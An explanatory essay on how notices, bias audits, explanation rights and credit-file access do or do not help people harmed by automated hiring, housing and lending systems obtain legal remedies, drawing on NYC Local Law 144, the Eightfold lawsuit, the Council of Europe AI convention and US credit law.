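# Which Disclosures Let People Harmed by AI Systems Get a Remedy

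## What a harmed person must know and prove

Employers, banks, landlords and welfare agencies use automated systems to score, rank and reject people. Some of these systems are short formulas, while others are machine-learning models whose own engineers often cannot trace how they reached a particular result. Companies also sell AI products, especially chatbots, directly to the public. All of these can hurt people. For example, a landlord's software might mix up two applicants with the same name, a family might lose its benefits because of a fraud score, or a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice. Some of the people hurt have a legal claim under rules much older than AI, such as the law of negligence or the rules that bind public authorities. To pursue it they need facts, which are usually held by the organisation that built or ran the system.

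The usual answer to this problem is disclosure, which means giving information about an AI system or its decisions to someone outside the team that runs it. Examples include a line in a job advert, a published audit, a letter giving reasons for a refusal, and a file that a judge orders a company to hand over. Policymakers like the idea. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a survey that found transparency or explainability in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents. Remedy gets less attention. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, many sets of AI governance principles make no provision for it. People often defend transparency by saying it helps victims get redress, but whether it does depends heavily on the kind of disclosure they get.

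### Remedies and who can order them

A remedy puts a harm right, and it takes four main forms. Reversal undoes the decision, as when an agency restores a benefit or an employer reads an application again. Correction fixes the data, which matters most for the next decision, because a false debt entry keeps lowering scores until somebody deletes it. Compensation pays for what the person lost. The fourth form is an order from a forum telling the organisation to stop. In 2018, Finland's non-discrimination tribunal prohibited a credit institution from judging an applicant by statistics about other people, based on criteria such as gender, first language and area of residence.

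Each form of remedy requires different facts. To reverse one decision, a person needs the file on that decision. An order to stop a practice may require only proof of how the system treats everyone. Compensation requires the most proof, because the claimant must show both a loss and that the wrong caused it. A disclosure that is useless for a compensation claim can therefore still be enough to end a practice.

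A single result often involves two organisations. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, such as an employer, bank or benefits agency, uses it on people. Someone rejected by a screening tool has normally dealt only with the deployer and may not know that a provider exists. A *forum* is any body that can order a remedy: a court, tribunal, regulator, ombudsman or internal appeal. Forums apply a *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which side loses when nobody establishes a fact. The complainant usually bears this burden, so a deployer that has lost or deleted its records may win because the evidence is missing.

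Legislators can shift that burden, and doing so can substitute for a disclosure. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled on a challenge by a man named Bridges to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Nobody had evidence that the software was biased, but Bridges won on that point because equality law required the police to take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it was not, and they had not done so. The court also held that commercial confidentiality did not reduce this duty. According to Chatham House, the ruling halted the force's use of the technology for a time, but the force has since resumed it for some purposes.

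### The steps from harm to remedy

Six steps lie between the harm and the remedy.

1. Learn that an automated system acted.
2. Identify who is answerable: the provider, the deployer or both.
3. Get the facts of one's own case, meaning the data that went in, the result that came out and what a human did with it.
4. Show a legal wrong. Plenty of bad decisions are lawful. The wrong might be false data, a skipped procedure or disparate impact, the theory under which a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.
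5. Show that the wrong caused the harm.
6. Reach a forum in time. Some deadlines run from the decision itself, however late the person discovers what happened.

Losses at these six steps compound. If, for illustration, 70 percent of the people who reach each step get past it, about 12 percent (0.7⁶) get past all six. A disclosure that gets everyone past one step raises this only to about 17 percent (0.7⁵). If nobody can get past one of the steps, for example because the company deleted every record, improving the other five does not help anyone get a remedy.

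*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the early part of the path to a remedy into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury when he tells himself that an experience has harmed him. In the paper's example, a shipyard worker with asbestosis goes years without doing this because he assumes that men who install insulation end up short of breath. He blames when he holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer at fault, and he claims when he asks them for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they refuse, offer only part of what he asked for, or stall in a way that he takes as resistance.

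Learning about the system and working out who is answerable are part of naming and blaming. Claiming starts when the person approaches the deployer or a forum. Getting the file and proving wrongdoing and causation mostly come later, in the part of the process that lawyers see. Automated refusals fit this scheme a little awkwardly, because a rejected applicant knows that she did not get the job but has no reason to think that somebody wronged her. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a mere wish, and she has only a wish until she learns that software discarded her application because of her date of birth.

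Only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, they wrote, and most drop out before anyone complains to the party responsible. Their paper proposes a framework and relies on earlier surveys for that claim, but people are probably no more likely to notice an injury that happens inside a company's software. They also suspected that reforms such as free legal help and small claims courts mainly serve people who already have a dispute, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else. A right to see one's file on request has the same weakness, because it mainly helps people who already suspect something. A low count of lawsuits or complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system does little harm.

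### From transparency to redress

The argument that transparency produces redress is easier to test as a list of premises:

- The information reaches the harmed person, or someone acting for them.
- It concerns their case.
- It is evidence of a legal wrong.
- They can put it before a forum.
- Therefore, disclosure gets harmed people a remedy.

The conclusion is too strong, because someone for whom every premise holds can still miss the deadline or lose on causation. "Makes a remedy possible" would be more accurate. The premise about the person's own case is also stricter than necessary when the aim is to stop a practice. With those changes the reasoning holds up well enough, but some of its factual premises may be false for any given notice or audit.

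There is decent evidence that a lack of information blocks remedies. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) compares cases from criminal justice, welfare, credit and hiring in several countries. It finds that bias and secrecy sustain each other, because nobody can review a biased result from an opaque system and so the bias continues. Johari acknowledges that the selection may favour systems whose harms surfaced through litigation or investigation, so the comparison cannot show how often other systems cause harm. Chatham House lists what a complainant may need to know: how the system's makers designed and tested it, how they intended it to operate, how it operated in the specific case, and what part humans played. This evidence suggests that information is often necessary for a remedy, but it does not show that information is sufficient.

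In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and argue that people sometimes treat seeing a system as if it were the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A tenant could have the complete source code of the score that led to her rejection and still have no tribunal to hear her complaint, no money for an expert, and no law that the code breaks. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, so a disclosure that no competent person examines is of little use.

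The best reply to Ananny and Crawford is that nearly all of their objection is right, but its force depends on what the disclosure is connected to. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, breaks accountability into an actor who provides information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow. The objection is decisive against a disclosure that comes with no forum and no consequences. It is much weaker against one that the law ties to a tribunal with powers, since a tribunal is not much use without information.

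Secrecy can also be the legal wrong. Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers, aiming to dismiss the ineffective ones. In 2017 a US district court let the teachers' claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. They did not first have to prove that any particular score was wrong. The case settled, and the district stopped using the algorithm.

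Part of the objection still holds. Critics whom O'Shaughnessy cites warn that explanations can shift the work of getting redress onto individuals. Chatham House observes that redress systems that rely on individual complaints cope better with a significant harm to a few people than with harms to a great many. Automated systems can easily cause small harms to a great many people. For those harms, disclosure may be more useful to a regulator, a union or a campaign group that can complain about the whole system.

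### Four questions and a refused tenant

For every notice, audit, log or file, it therefore matters who receives it, whether it concerns one decision, a group of people or a whole system, and how long the information lasts. It also matters who can enforce the disclosure, meaning who can act if the information never comes or turns out to be false.

Take an invented case. Marta applies for a flat. The letting agent, who is the deployer, runs her application through a screening product that a software company provides. The product returns a score of 540, the agent accepts nobody below 600, and Marta gets a short email turning her down. The software has in fact attached another woman's unpaid rent to Marta's record. Suppose that local law produces four disclosures:

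| Disclosure | Who receives it | What it concerns | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the application form: the agent may use automated tools | Every applicant | The whole system | Until the agent rewrites the form | A regulator |
| Published audit of average scores by ethnic group | Anyone who looks | Groups | One year | A regulator |
| Email with the reason "score too low" | Marta | One decision | As long as she keeps it | Marta, before a tribunal |
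| Screening record with her data and score | Marta, if she asks | One decision | 90 days | Marta, before a tribunal |

Only the screening record shows the other woman's debt, and so the mix-up over names. The line in the form at least lets Marta suspect that software was involved. The audit might find no problem, because a mix-up like this need not show up in group averages. The email gives her only a number, so she has no reason to blame anyone but herself. If she asks for the record on day 100, it will be gone, and she will have little evidence to meet her burden of proof at the tribunal.

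Say she asks on day 20. Correction should now be easy. Reversal is no use, as somebody else lives in the flat. For money she must show cause, and here the record of her own case is not enough. If the false debt took 80 points off, her true score was 620 and she would have passed. If it took off 40, her true score was 580 and the agent would have turned her down anyway, so the error was real but did not lose her this flat. To find out which, she needs the weight that the software gives to a rent debt, which the provider knows, and the cut-off of 600, which the agent knows. Neither figure is in any of her four disclosures. (And a score of 620 only shows that she would have cleared the cut-off; the agent might still have preferred another applicant.)

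### What international texts say about remedy

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) devote one of their three parts to access to remedy, though they are not a treaty. Principle 25 asks states to take appropriate steps so that people who suffer business-related abuses on their territory have access to effective remedy. The official commentary, reprinted in the non-profit Shift's *Pillar 3*, goes beyond reversal, correction, money and an order to stop, and also lists apologies, rehabilitation and punitive sanctions such as fines. A fine may deter the next offence, but by itself it does not improve the harmed person's situation. The principles also recommend that businesses set up or join grievance mechanisms. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' later report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment*, applies the principles to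 states and companies that use AI without developing it, a group that includes most deployers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further and written a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, comes close to making the premises of the transparency argument legal duties (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 14 requires states to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to affected persons. The information must be sufficient for affected persons to contest the decision, and they must have an effective way to complain to an authority. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says these duties are needed because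 affected people may never become aware of the harm, or may lack the information to use their rights.

The treaty gives states a lot of discretion. The duty to give people enough information to contest a decision applies only where a system made or "substantially informed" it, and each state defines "substantially informed". The treaty covers public authorities directly. For private businesses, such as Marta's letting agent, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take other measures. Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

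The convention binds no one yet because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) received it from the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

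Even if Article 14 were in force, it would not settle Marta's case. It does not set how long a company must keep the information, so the 90-day deletion could still be allowed. It binds states, so whether she could enforce anything against the letting agent would depend on the law her own country passed to implement it.

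## Notices and published bias audits in hiring

Lawmakers trying to regulate hiring software have mostly asked for two disclosures, often in the same statute. In a notice, an employer tells an applicant that it will use, or has used, an automated system on her. In a published audit, it reports how groups of applicants fared under the system, such as the shares of women and men who got through. Marta had both, but neither revealed the false debt, because a notice contains no results and an audit reports them only for whole groups.

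An audit that compares results across groups is evidence of a legal wrong only where unequal results can be unlawful, as they can be in the United States under the theory of disparate impact.

### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

The theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. This kept out many more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements had anything to do with the work. The Court held them unlawful without requiring proof that the company meant to discriminate. Congress later wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

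A claim has the same three stages whether a person or a program sorts the applicants. First, the worker shows that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

The opening stage is mostly arithmetic, and its usual tool is the impact ratio:

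impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a retailer's screening tool passes some of 1,000 applicants on to a human recruiter:

| Group | Applied | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 350 | 154 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.72 |

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In this example, four-fifths of the highest rate is 40 percent, so 100 Black applicants would have had to pass, and only 90 did. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above four-fifths or find none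 when it is below.

Any one of the 160 rejected Black applicants knows only her own result, so she cannot work any of this out. Calculating the ratio takes six numbers, the number of applicants and the number who passed in each group. Only the retailer or its software supplier could have them, and even they may not, because many applicants decline to state their race.

The ratio would not get her the job either. If Black applicants had passed at the white rate, 125 would have gone through instead of 90. Those 35 people are among the 160 who failed, so she has about a 22 percent chance of being one of them, well short of the more-likely-than-not standard that civil courts usually apply to causation. The ratio might help to stop the practice, but it would not by itself get her compensation.

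### What New York City requires

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies audit commercial hiring software for bias. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* has applied since July 2023, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool on them.

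According to *NYC Local Law 144* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, the notice covers the qualifications and characteristics that the tool evaluates, the type and source of the data, how long the employer keeps the data, and how to request an alternative process. The employer has to explain how to make this request but does not have to grant it unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. DLA Piper therefore overstates this last item when it describes it as a right to opt out.

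*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) makes that point and also identifies the law's largest gap. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore run the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own procedure. Nobody outside the company can check that description, and the law provides no way to challenge it.

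These notices and audits do very little for a rejected applicant. The employer doesn't have to give her a score, explain its decision or reconsider her. The law only requires employers to report the impact ratios and does not forbid disparate impact. She can't sue under it, though she can still use other discrimination laws. She can complain to the DCWP, which can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but none of that money goes to her.

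### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a dedicated applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

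The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also never applied, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. More fundamentally, the low count is hard to interpret because an employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

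Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 satisfies Local Law 144 but gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination suit. The fine for one continuous violation is at most $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and such a suit can cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are consistent with employers withholding bad audits but don't prove it. Of the 386 that Wright and colleagues collected, nine were below 0.8.

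*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examined the contents of published audits. The researchers gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all of these low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex.

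The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues counted ratios while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If nine in 386 fall below the line and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would include at least one. The 53 percent figure is therefore less damning than it first appears, since a long table will often contain a low ratio by chance.

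Missing data is a worse problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If *s* of the *n* people known to be in a group passed, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the impact ratio for women is 0.8, exactly at the threshold. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who failed, the women's rate would drop to 40/150 and the ratio to 0.53. If all 50 were women who passed, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2.

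By that method, 70 percent of the ratios could actually have been under 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the applicants whose group was unknown probably did not all belong to the same one. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Many of these audits probably cannot show whether the true ratio is under 0.8.

Other defects make an audit nearly useless to a particular applicant. Employers may rely on data the vendor has pooled from many customers, so a company's published table may include little or none of its own hiring data. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for. Some employers also replaced the old audit when they posted a new one, so an applicant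 rejected in 2023 who looked in 2024 might find only figures for a different year.

For tools that give scores, the required statistic can also miss discrimination. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men. The interview rates are 8 percent for men and 2 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

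### The employers' side

Employers also have reasonable grounds to object to these audits. Most lease their tools and cannot see the training data or inner workings, so they must pay an outside auditor every year to study something that another company controls. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who gave up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used such systems elsewhere but not for New York jobs. It is unclear whether this was good for applicants, because no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

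The statistical objection is stronger, because one applicant can greatly change the ratio for a small group. If five people from a small group apply and one passes, while half of the largest group pass, the impact ratio is 0.4. If one more passed, it would be 0.8. Publishing the first figure could make a company look racist because of a single application. The city partly accepted this argument and lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. As a result, a fifth of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were missing, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, which is why the law lets the employer try to justify a practice that produces a low one.

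But the same statistics mislead in the employer's favour at least as easily. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not include the number of applicants in each group. I would not take a good or bad ratio from these documents at face value, and a court is unlikely to do so.

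### Enforcement before and after December 2025

Without a right to sue, applicants depend on the DCWP to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its formal workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office.

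The complaints channel also worked poorly. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, to ask about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the figure as nine of twelve calls and adds that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Because calls often failed to reach the department and applicants often could not know that a tool had screened them, the low count is not evidence that applicants were satisfied.

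Enforcement has since become more serious, at least in resources. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His early targets have included pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes may well produce more and better audits, but they do not change what the law offers a rejected applicant.

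### The Eightfold lawsuit

Two job seekers have tried a different route, a lawsuit that would give applicants the right to see their hidden scores. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court on behalf of themselves and other applicants. Eightfold sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal (Fortune, 2026). It had published New York-style audit forms before the suit.

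Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. The software compares an applicant's profile with the job, people who have done that job well and the hiring manager, and uses millions of past applications to predict the applicant's chance of success. The complaint alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal on 17 December 2025, but got no interview and never saw a score.

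The legal theory rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 because companies were selling files on people to lenders, insurers and employers, and the people in the files could not see or correct them. Under the Act, a consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, and that a business uses in deciding whether to hire her. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to third parties. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold does this and that its score is a consumer report.

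If they are right, several long-standing duties already apply. Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. The agency must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, show her the information and its sources on request, and investigate whatever she disputes. For wilful violations she can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, and a similar California statute provides $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater. She does not have to prove that the algorithm was biased or that she would otherwise have got the job, the two requirements that defeated the applicant in the retailer example.

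Eightfold denies the allegations. The National Law Review quotes its statement that the platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers." In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that the Act does not cover its software, which employers build into their own systems for internal use.

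Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers Eightfold's scores depends largely on where the data comes from. The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy to claim that the platform uses data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources, as well as data it already holds about applicants. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that a court could see the product as an internal scoring tool if most of the inputs come from the employer. It also notes that courts have sometimes treated evaluative and predictive reports as consumer reports, so a score is not exempt from the Act just because an algorithm produced it. The plaintiffs also rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said that a company scoring workers with data from beyond the employer could be covered. Such guidance does not bind courts,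 and an agency can withdraw it.

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026), a business litigator, defends the company. He argues that an AI tool responds when somebody activates it, rather than compiling reports about people on its own initiative, so the responsibility lies with the employer who controls it. The point about activation is weak, since a credit bureau also sends a report when a bank asks for one. His point about control is better. If the employer chooses the data, runs the system and decides how long to keep the output, Eightfold looks much more like a supplier of record-keeping tools than a company that investigates people. Polenberg would leave new duties to legislatures.

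The defendant moved the case to a federal court in California, where the case was still at the pleading stage on 29 April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). At that stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then entitle them to a remedy. A ruling on the motion would settle whether the plaintiffs' theory can work and leave the dispute about data sources for later.

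### Does a notice have to name names?

Advocates of better notices could conclude that a notice helps only if it names the tool, its maker and a place to complain. Going by DCI Consulting's list of its contents, the New York notice does not have to include any of these.

The case for naming the software's maker is good. Kistler could sue Eightfold only because she knew it existed, and the complaint mentions one visible trace of the company, the words "eightfold.ai/careers" in the application form's web address. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, who accuse Workday, another software provider, of screening them out of jobs at other companies, also had to know whose software it was. In June 2026, Workday had to keep defending that case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). An applicant who knows only the employer's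 name may never notice that the same product rejected her at ten companies.

The Comptroller's test calls support telling people in the notice where to complain. But how much this helps them depends on the powers of the office that receives the complaint. Even a perfect notice under Local Law 144, with the DCWP's direct number displayed prominently, would lead at best to a fine for a missing audit.

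The word "only" goes too far, though. A disabled applicant who learns that a timed video test will score her can ask for an accommodation before she takes it, without needing to know who made it. The three names also would not give Kistler what she wanted. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me", she said (*New York Times*, quoted in the National Law Review). The Fair Credit Reporting Act would give her that while the employer can still change its mind, because the employer must hand over the report before then. A notice with all three names but no right to the record would tell her where to complain but give her no evidence.

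### State laws

States have begun to write their own rules on AI in employment, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers on the growing number of them. State law matters more now because a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Individuals can still bring disparate impact claims, but they would have little federal help.

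Illinois gives applicants the most useful combination of notice and remedy. HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect in January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment, hiring and promotion. It also prohibits them from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Failing to give the notice is a civil rights violation, which a person can take to the state's human rights department and then to court. In New York City, enforcement over a missing notice involves only the employer and the DCWP.

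Colorado passed an act with fuller duties in 2024, then postponed those duties before they took effect. As first passed, the act required notice before a decision and, after an unfavourable one, a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. On paper, this covered nearly everything Marta lacked, but the act left enforcement to the attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue under it.

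Mills reports that since October 2026, employers making mass layoffs in Connecticut have had to disclose in writing whether AI contributed. The disclosure does not help people whom software kept from being hired.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring systems. Applicants can sue under that law once they have filed a complaint with the state, but the regulations do not require employers to notify each applicant that such a system is being used. The state's privacy regulations will require that notice from January 2027, for larger businesses whose systems replace or largely replace human judgment in hiring. Applicants will also be able to ask these businesses how the system reached its result in their case. If the employer ignores the request, the applicant cannot sue over that and has to persuade the state's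 privacy agency or attorney general to act.

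## Reasons for a refusal: explanation rights in credit

Lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer than employers have. Congress added the duty to American credit law in 1976, when clerks often calculated credit scores by adding up points on a sheet. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a broader right since 2018. But "explanation" can mean at least four kinds of information, each of which a refused applicant can use differently.

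### One refused loan, four kinds of information

Suppose Marta, whose file wrongly shows another woman's unpaid rent, now asks a bank for a car loan. The bank's system adds up points for five factors and accepts anyone who scores 200 or more. Marta scores 160.

| Factor | Marta's record | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,600 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
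| Unpaid debts on file | One | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20% | 50 | 42 | 35 |
| Time at address | 7 months | 15 | 21 | 18 |
| Total | | 160 | 203 | 181 |

Someone with no unpaid debts gets 55 points for that factor, and someone whose oldest account is at least eight years old gets 70 points for account age.

| Kind of information | What Marta would receive | What she could do with it |
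|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | "Unpaid debts on file; length of credit history" | Suspect a mistake, if she knows she has no unpaid debts |
| General logic of the model | The system scores five factors, and applicants need 200 points | Very little, since every applicant gets the same text |
| Counterfactual (what would have changed the result) | With no unpaid debts she would have scored 205 and got the loan | Show that the debt decided the result |
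| Her own data | An entry for unpaid rent, with the landlord's name and the date | Prove that the debt is not hers |

Marta could not show that the false debt had cost her the flat. A counterfactual explanation would show that she would have got the flat without the debt, and it would not have to reveal the whole formula. She would also need her data to show that the debt was false.

A weakness of counterfactuals is that there are usually several. Marta would also have scored 205 if her oldest account were eight years old. A bank could truthfully tell her this, and she would conclude that she had to wait five years.

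Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). In their method a computer looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that gives the result she wanted. It searches for the altered data *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is her real data, *f* is the model, *y′* is the result she wanted and *d* measures how far the altered data is from the real data. The number λ sets how strictly the search insists on the wanted result. But whether one debt fewer is a smaller change than five more years of credit history depends on how *d* compares debts with years. Wachter and her co-authors suggest scaling each factor by how much it varies among people, and giving applicants several different counterfactuals. Several would help Marta, as one of them would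 probably mention the debt.

### What an American lender must write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and requires them to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the detailed requirements in a rule called Regulation B.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and name the lender and the federal agency that supervises it. The lender must also either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she asks within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to answer.

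A lender must give its principal reasons for a refusal, and failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason. The letting agent's email to Marta, "score too low", would therefore break this rule if a lender sent it. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The agency thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

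Lenders have some freedom in choosing which factors to list. The interpretation accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and it also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Against those who just passed, Marta's largest shortfall is 35 points for unpaid debts, followed by 15 for account age. Against all applicants, it is 23 points for account age, followed by 20 for unpaid debts. A lender that wrote only one reason would send her to check her file under one method and would give her no cause to check it under the other. (No principal reason may be missing from the list, so a careful lender would name both.)

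Choosing the reasons is harder with machine-learning models because they don't assign points to each factor. Lenders often use approximations such as Shapley values, which divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the factors. The resulting reasons again depend on the reference score.

An applicant whose lender ignores these duties can sue under ECOA for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But the rule does not require the lender to reconsider her application.

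### The credit file and how to dispute it

If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute behind the Eightfold lawsuit, also requires it to name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. The lender must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB warns that these factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal. ECOA requires the lender to explain its own decision, and the factors explain only the bureau's score.

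Marta then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of her file, where she finds the unpaid rent. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the company that supplied the data. Marta must dispute the error with the bureau before she can sue the supplier for failing to investigate, because the supplier's enforceable duty to investigate begins only when the bureau passes on her dispute.

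The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and at most 45. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, so Marta does not have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else. Not having to prove this probably helps her as much as the disclosure does. After a deletion, she can have the bureau notify any lender that received her report in the past six months. No law then obliges the bank to lend to her, but she can apply again, because a loan, unlike the flat, is still available.

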